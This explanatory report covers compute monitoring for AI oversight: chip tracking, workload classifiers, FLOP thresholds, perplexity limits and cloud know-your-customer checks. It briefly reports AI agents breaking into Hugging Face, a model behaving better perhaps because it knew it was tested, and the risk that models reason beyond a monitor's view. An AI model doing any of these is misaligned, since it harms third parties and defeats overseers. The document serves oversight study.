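# Overseeing AI development with compute monitoring and existing security tools

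## What is being watched, and by whom

Compute monitoring is a way of overseeing AI development by tracking the computers it runs on. Compute means the computing work that chips do, counted in operations. A government that wants to know who is building a very capable AI model will find the hardware easier to track than the ideas and data, which travel as files that anyone can copy. The hardware is physical, few companies can make the best of it, and it uses a lot of electricity. Organisations also run security software on their laptops, servers and networks. These tools are older and separate from compute monitoring, and they become relevant once somebody has finished a model and put it to use.

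### Chips, clusters and training

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. A node is a single computer containing a few of these chips. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can share a job, and a data centre is the building that holds the clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. A workload is any computing job that runs there.

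According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), most AI developers rent their computing from cloud providers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

Training is the computing that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Both start with a forward pass, in which data go through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same data.

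Inference still accounts for most of what AI chips do, because a company trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that inference made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. An overseer looking for training has to distinguish it from a much larger volume of ordinary use.

A large training job is detectable because of its size. It needs thousands or tens of thousands of the best chips, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of those, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the job, so they need very fast links. In 2024 that still meant putting them in one place, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Sastry and colleagues calculated the power needed for a 20,000-chip cluster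 that Amazon had announced. Nvidia sells the chips in systems of eight that each draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 systems would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Such a site can cover several football fields and needs permits and an allocation of grid power.

Sastry and colleagues accept that an operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. They also warn that training spread over many smaller sites would weaken the whole argument if it became practical. Even when a data centre is found, it probably runs other work alongside AI, and satellite photographs cannot distinguish the two. A confirmed training job may also be harmless, because a model for medicine and a model for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and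 data.

### The job and the finished software

Training produces a file of weights, which leaves almost none of the traces that the training job did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the proposal on which much of this field builds, notes that people can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer GPUs. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it openly.

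An overseer may be watching either the computing job that trains a model or the finished model acting on computers, especially as an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to do things like run commands and browse websites. An agent leaves the same traces as other software when it starts programs, opens files or connects to servers. Security teams have recorded these events for years on endpoints, the machines on which people and programs work. They mainly use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which can also block a program or isolate a machine.

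Compute monitoring is mainly used to track computing jobs such as training runs, and endpoint and network tools are mainly used to track software. Compute monitoring can also detect mass deployment, because serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips in data centres, but it cannot detect a single copy running on a laptop.

### Who could watch, and what they can already see

The company that develops the model knows the most, because it has the code, data and purpose of every job, and it could record them all. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches the log behind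 such a report. Each row gives the type of workload, the user, the type of chip, the model, the data and the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). One mock entry shows a named employee's research job using 96,000 GPU-hours. But the company also has the most to lose from an honest log, and Lifland notes that a cheat would do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

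Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and reviewed published privacy policies to find out what data providers collect in the normal course of business.

| Kind of data | Does the provider already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records: chips rented, hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
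| Cluster readings: power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | To a degree, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node readings: how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To a degree, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data, training settings | No, by design | The provider cannot normally inspect them |

The middle rows are the most useful. A provider can use billing records alone to work out the most computing a customer could have done, and the readings help it guess what sort of job it was. The bottom row matters just as much, because a provider may well be able to tell that a customer is training something large, but not what the model is for or which data went into it. Some AI companies run their own data centres, so they are their own providers, and Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to them.

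Chip makers know what they have built and to whom they first sold it. They also decide what a chip can report about itself. Nvidia's data-centre and consumer GPUs have counters for measures such as power, temperature and memory use, and whoever runs the machine can read this data, called telemetry. But a maker's sales records go out of date as chips change hands, and Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, many of which governments might be unable to locate.

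Regulators mostly see what others report to them. A US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute) from October 2023 until the government rescinded the order in January 2025. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Regulators can learn a good deal from such audits, but only while the companies continue to agree to them.

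Foreign inspectors have the hardest position, since a whole state may be trying to deceive them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives them two tasks. They must check that the state's declared uses of large-scale compute were what it claimed, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in spare capacity at a known site or in a secret data centre. Rival states can already draw on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, supplemented by satellite images. Baker and colleagues expect that other states could get round the technical methods, whether these operate on the chip or beside it, until much more research is done.

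Security teams watch the software, but how well their existing tools cover AI agents is disputed, and there is little public evidence. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, told the trade magazine CSO that such tools already capture the kinds of behaviour needed to track agents. eSecurity Planet's *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* is much less confident, because EDR typically looks for malicious behaviour, and an AI program running locally with a valid signature from its maker does not look malicious. Network tools miss any activity that never leaves the machine. Both accounts could be right, since a tool may record everything an agent does without being set up to identify the agent.

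### How near is near-term?

People call these measures near-term because much of the recording already happens for other reasons. Providers log usage to bill customers and keep the hardware working. Companies install EDR to catch intruders. Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia chips report as standard, and reading them once a second did not measurably slow the work. In such cases, an overseer needs permission and some analysis more than new equipment.

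That is a fair description of a cloud provider looking at its own customers, or of a company keeping a log, but not of arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of the options, concluded that verification is likely feasible even if states need it very soon, but that the vast majority of the approaches it covers require years of research and development first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for verification hardware between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In a LessWrong post from December 2026, David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres switch back on.

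### From a proposal to measurements

Shavit's March 2023 paper considers how a verifier, such as a domestic regulator or another country, could check whether a developer has followed the rules on training. It assumes the developer will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Drawing on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or bombs, Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record the weights in their memory for inspectors to check. The paper lists problems the design has yet to solve. It deliberately excludes small jobs and personal computers, partly because policing them would mean surveillance of individual citizens.

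In 2024, researchers studied what was possible without new chips, which put cloud providers at the centre of the discussion. Software could already tell kinds of computing job apart by their readings, but researchers had mostly shown this for users with no reason to disguise their jobs. Experiments involving users who had such a reason followed in 2026. In June of that year, Rahman and Tajdari reported a workload classifier (a program that guesses from readings what kind of job is running) that identified whether a chip was being used for training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult unexpected workloads.

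In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) moved the sensor outside the chip. A probe measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200, and a classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a meter of this general kind on five loads that involved no training, including a stream of inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and all five scored as training. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead tested whether the electric current fit what the operator had declared. In under four years, the subject had gone from a design on paper to measured detection rates, but only for single chips and small groups of them, far short of a cluster with tens of thousands.

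### Three questions for every tool

A monitoring tool can detect activity only on the systems it covers. Even a perfect classifier in a cloud provider's data centre cannot detect activity on chips the provider does not own, and a network monitor will not detect an agent that works entirely on one laptop. Coverage is easy to overlook because published accuracy figures are based only on machines that were already being monitored.

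Whether the overseer can trust the readings depends heavily on who runs the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only the software inside a rented machine, from an owner, who controls the full software stack and could tamper with the counters or feed the monitor invented readings. Their results hold against an owner only if the hardware prevents both. An external meter, a sensor that belongs to the verifier, avoids invented readings, but the October experiments showed that a genuine reading can still support the wrong conclusion.

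A cloud provider can act on the readings at once by cutting off a customer's account, which providers routinely do. But Heim and colleagues found that a provider can't switch off one particular model among a customer's jobs without access to the customer's code or data. Inspection is slower. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would learn whether a forbidden training run had taken place in the past few months. That is enough to punish a developer and may deter one, but by then the weights could be on many other machines.

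## Counting compute and choosing a reporting threshold

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a model or meet other duties. Compute suits this purpose largely because a developer has to commit chips before a training run starts, so it can estimate the total before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives two more reasons. Third parties such as cloud providers may be able to check the figure without seeing a developer's code, and a high total identifies the companies with the most money to spend.

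### Two ways to count

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, does 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days. Five times as many chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

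This method needs records of how many chips the job used, their type, how long they ran and their utilisation. A cloud provider's bills show everything except utilisation, so they give only an upper limit, which assumes 100% utilisation. Even at 100%, these 10,000 chips would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁵. Any error in the utilisation figure changes the result by the same proportion. If the true figure in the example were 30%, the same 29 days would come to 7.5 × 10²⁴.

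A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the usual gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at about twofold on older Nvidia chips and 4.4-fold on the Rubin generation. If a record omits the number format, the compute estimate can therefore be wrong by the same factor.

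The parameter method starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Only active parameters count because many models use just a fraction of their weights on any one token. The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token, with two in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and four in the backward pass.

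This method requires records of the model's design and the amount of training data, which normally only the developer has. Meta published these details for its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues put that model's main training run at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens by the formula. The 10,000 chips in the example above would take about 110 days to complete the run.

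The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the average difference was a factor of about 1.4, although the spread was wide (a standard deviation of 0.68). Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each.

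Asking for both figures also allows them to be compared. The hardware figure typically includes everything the chips did, so it is an upper limit, while the parameter figure includes only the training that the developer has described. A large gap between them may mean that the developer left something out or made a mistake, but it doesn't show which. Verifying a declared count requires evidence from outside the developer's own records.

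A factor of 1.4 makes no difference for most models, since the thresholds in use are ten times apart. Llama 3, for example, is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ on any reasonable estimate. But a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ could fall on either side of the lower threshold.

### What goes into the total

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then makes it useful, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well.

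When pretraining took nearly all the compute, it hardly mattered whether a count included the rest. Erben and colleagues estimate that one post-training stage of Llama 3, in which the model learned from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, post-training took about 20% of the total.

RL also makes the count harder to define, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on the resulting move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A count that included only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

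Erben and colleagues propose to count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training material that depends on the current state of that model. This rule includes AlphaGo Zero's search but excludes the compute used to produce a standard dataset, because other developers could reuse the dataset. Developers could skip detailed accounting for operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it.

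The rule can exclude compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by other AI models. The developers of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, had a pool of models answer prompts and another capable model grade the answers. Because someone else could reuse the graded answers, most of the compute used to produce them is left out of Tülu's total, even though it was used solely to improve a model. Erben and colleagues accept that every definition gives developers a reason to favour methods that fall outside it.

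### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has the lower of the two thresholds in use. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

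The developer must send the notification within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues would prefer a first notice when the developer decides how many chips to give the training run, typically three to four weeks before training begins. Fuller reports would follow once training ends and once the model is final. The early notice would give the regulator time to prepare but would contain little about risk.

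In the United States, the federal threshold of 10²⁶ ended in January 2025, when the executive order that set it was revoked. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that crosses it counts as a frontier model and is subject to mandatory safety requirements.

In October 2026, a draft bill by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was circulating in Congress with a lower federal threshold of 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would also have overridden a good deal of state law. Because of this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

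| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | State laws; both still used this figure in December 2026 reporting |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | Draft, circulating in October 2026 |

### Do the most capable models still cross the line?

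A threshold is a fixed number, but the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated these efficiency gains at about sixfold a year.

At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a developer could match it with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The second figure is below even the EU's threshold. A developer who still used 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would get a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ to train today. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

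The rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it directly by training small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, which is slightly less than doubling each year. After two years at that pace, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model would still take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as at the faster rate.

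There are good reasons to expect faster gains at the frontier than in this experiment. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a millionth of the EU threshold, and many improvements help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*: a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP might make it four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The experiment also left out post-training and any techniques that AI companies keep secret.

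On 4 December 2026, one of those companies, Anthropic, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The statement, by co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), alongside data on how well successive Claude models predict text. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has become the main source of growth in capability. A developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

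"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. A threshold of 10²⁶ may therefore still catch the best models while missing some that are close behind. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP only days before the disclosure. Both accounts could be accurate for different models, but a regulator who relied on the larger figure would have overestimated how much compute a highly capable model needs.

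According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

backslashN draws a broader conclusion from the disclosure, which is that it is bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner.

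Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level still takes 10²⁶. These figures are guesses. A run can fall below a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and still be easy to notice, since even 10²⁵ FLOP keeps 10,000 chips busy for a month, and few organisations have that many. As methods become more efficient, runs therefore fall below the legal threshold before they become hard to detect, though their physical traces shrink at the same rate as the compute they need.

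### Moving the line

One reply to these objections is that a threshold was only meant as a first filter. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for experts to examine properly. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability over time.

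A filter still has to select the right models, so they also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while regulators' limited capacity and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. In 2025 Erben and colleagues favored raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It had earlier supported California's SB 53, which uses 10²⁶, as a starting point.

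The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the threshold. A regulator with a small staff needs a high threshold to keep the list of models short. A regulator who wants to examine every model above a certain level of ability has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and the list grows each time.

A lower reporting threshold would cover more models, and Sacks and McCandlish focus on its effects on different companies. Sacks argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, which could give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently and would have more models covered. A start-up that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with ordinary methods may produce a much weaker model than Anthropic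 would with the same compute, but the threshold applies equally to both. Anthropic's recommendation partly addresses this by applying only to large developers.

The threshold could also adjust automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would keep the list short without constant legislation, but it works only if the largest runs produce the best models. A company that matched the largest run's model with a twentieth of the compute would not have to report. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which leading companies usually keep secret.

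Counting post-training compute more fully is generally sensible, but it doesn't fix the 10²⁶ threshold because, according to backslashN, McCandlish has clarified that the Claude figures already include RL.

### Measuring prediction instead of compute

If compute is becoming a weaker indicator of ability, a regulator could try to measure ability more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

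Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text that it has not seen before. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The test looks at the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in the test. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the loss, and lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code, where the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

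Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki argues for using loss on the grounds that it sums up broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, and is available before RL begins.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and objects to using it as a limit. The first objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns through RL. Kaplan compared it with an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 gives them:

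| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies test on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and capability also seems to drift over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

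Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily distort loss once it became a limit. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer could make the loss look worse and lose almost no business. To make the finished model score badly on ability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch that lie.

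Kaplan also worries that if a limit held back pretraining, laboratories would probably apply more RL to smaller models. Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous, because intense RL magnifies any mistake in how the training scores the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest. This is thin evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining has its own risk, since it can let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

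Other readers viewed Pachocki's proposal more favorably. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point about RL and adds that companies are difficult to compare because scores depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz still finds the measure highly useful for following one company's models over time. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called the measure much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training.

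However, perplexity lacks the main advantage of compute for an outside overseer, who cannot work out a model's loss from a bill or a power meter. The overseer has to run the model on suitable text or trust the developer's figure, and OpenAI's own test text is confidential code. Loss also becomes available only once pretraining is under way. Perplexity would be a reasonable second test for models that a compute threshold has already flagged, but a poor way to find undeclared models.

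### Counting more than one run

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also measuring the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some of this information, including how the company divides its compute between uses.

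A capability index would have shown one change that pretraining loss did not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and RL. But like loss, the index requires access to the model, and it can be scored only when there is something to test.

Compute can also remain the measure if the count covers more than a single run. Kaplan has little faith in the size of one run as a measure of ability, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, and a threshold for individual models misses much of this. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the compute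 a company uses to make its AI more capable. They would exclude categories such as narrowly defined safety research, but count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because generous exceptions would encourage companies to relabel their work.

This approach works better when training is efficient, since a company that needs less compute for each run would still have to fit all its runs and experiments under one limit. But it requires a judgement about the purpose of each job, which neither formula provides. It also works only if the overseer knows about all the chips a company uses, including those it rents.

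## Finding out who owns and rents the chips

Every compute count is based on a number of chips, so an overseer has to know who bought them, where they are now and who is using them. The owner and the user are often different companies in different countries, and the chip maker may not know who the user is.

Rented chips are easier to oversee than sold ones. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a government cannot recall an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can withdraw access at any time.

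### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a provider could play for a regulator. As a securer, it protects the models and data on its machines from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident back to a real company. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether they have met their duties, such as reporting a training run above a threshold. As an enforcer, it refuses or withdraws compute when a customer breaks the rules.

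Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to people who violate certain rules. Banks do much the same for financial transactions, and most of what follows is modeled on them.

### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider verifies who is renting its computers. Egan and Heim proposed a KYC scheme in 2023, when US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of compute. They suggested setting it initially at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time that cost an estimated $50 million to train.

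The provider first collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and checks them against government registers. Egan and Heim say that requiring customers to be legal entities also makes it harder for a rogue AI system to rent compute for itself.

A properly registered company can still be a front, so the provider would next identify the beneficial owners, the people who really control it. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would record each owner's name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number.

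Finding out who owns and rents chips has become harder to do well in the United States. In 2023 the Treasury was about to require companies to disclose their owners to a federal database, because shell companies had been hindering its investigations. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Treasury permanently exempted US businesses in August 2026. Banks had hoped to use the database to check their own customers. Without it, cloud providers would also have to rely more on what customers choose to tell them.

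The customer then describes in broad terms what the compute is for and names anyone it will sublet to. Egan and Heim concede that this statement is hard for a provider to verify without seeing the customer's code or data. They suggest comparing the stated purpose with the order, since the type of cluster, the links between the chips and the number of hours tend to differ between uses.

The provider also compares the customer with the government's "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on a US sanctions list, an unclear source of money, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider would report a match to the government, and export rules might require it to refuse the customer.

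### Chip-hours and early warnings

After the contract is signed, the provider keeps tracking the customer's total compute, which it can do using the chip-hours on its bills. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least about 2.8 million chip-hours.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which providers would set warnings at defined fractions of the threshold. If these were 50% and 80%, a customer with 10,000 chips, using 240,000 chip-hours a day, would trigger the first warning after about six days and the second after about nine, and would reach the threshold in less than twelve. That leaves little time to investigate who owns a company. The contract for a large order usually states the total compute, which lets the provider finish its checks before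 the job starts. The warnings are more useful for customers who begin small and keep buying.

Bills don't show utilisation, so the warnings come early. Customers who are only running finished models also trigger them, because inference and training look the same on a bill.

A more serious weakness is that a provider can count only its own chip-hours, so a customer that spreads its work over several providers may stay below the threshold at each. Ansari rates KYC checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no new research, and identifies coordination between providers as the difficult part.

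Banks have had the same problem. US law requires them to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their payments, which is now a crime called structuring. Egan and Heim expect providers to recognise when one entity is posing as several customers, and want them to share information about customers who buy from more than one provider. But US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, so Egan and Heim also ask the government to publish guidance on what is allowed.

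### What US law asks for now

The United States began to build a general scheme with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order told cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a highly capable model. It also set the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold and required reports on clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips of the speed used above. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the customer checks to domestic companies, but the government revoked the whole order in January 2025.

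Most customer checks in current US law come from export controls, which are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls.

| Measure | What it asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their training of highly capable models | Revoked in January 2025 |
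| AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for AI chip exports worldwide, with countries in tiers | Issued in January 2025, unenforced from May 2025, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| Rule on chip exports to China | Recipients screen the people who use the chips remotely | Published in January 2026 |
| Rule on remote access | A licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
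| Chip Security Act | A way to verify where advanced chips are | Bill before Congress |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it easier to get permission to sell certain chips to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. One condition is that the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, so the US government relies on a company in China to do this screening.

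The November rule deals with chips that never enter China. A Chinese company that could not legally buy these chips could rent them in a third country, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent such arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

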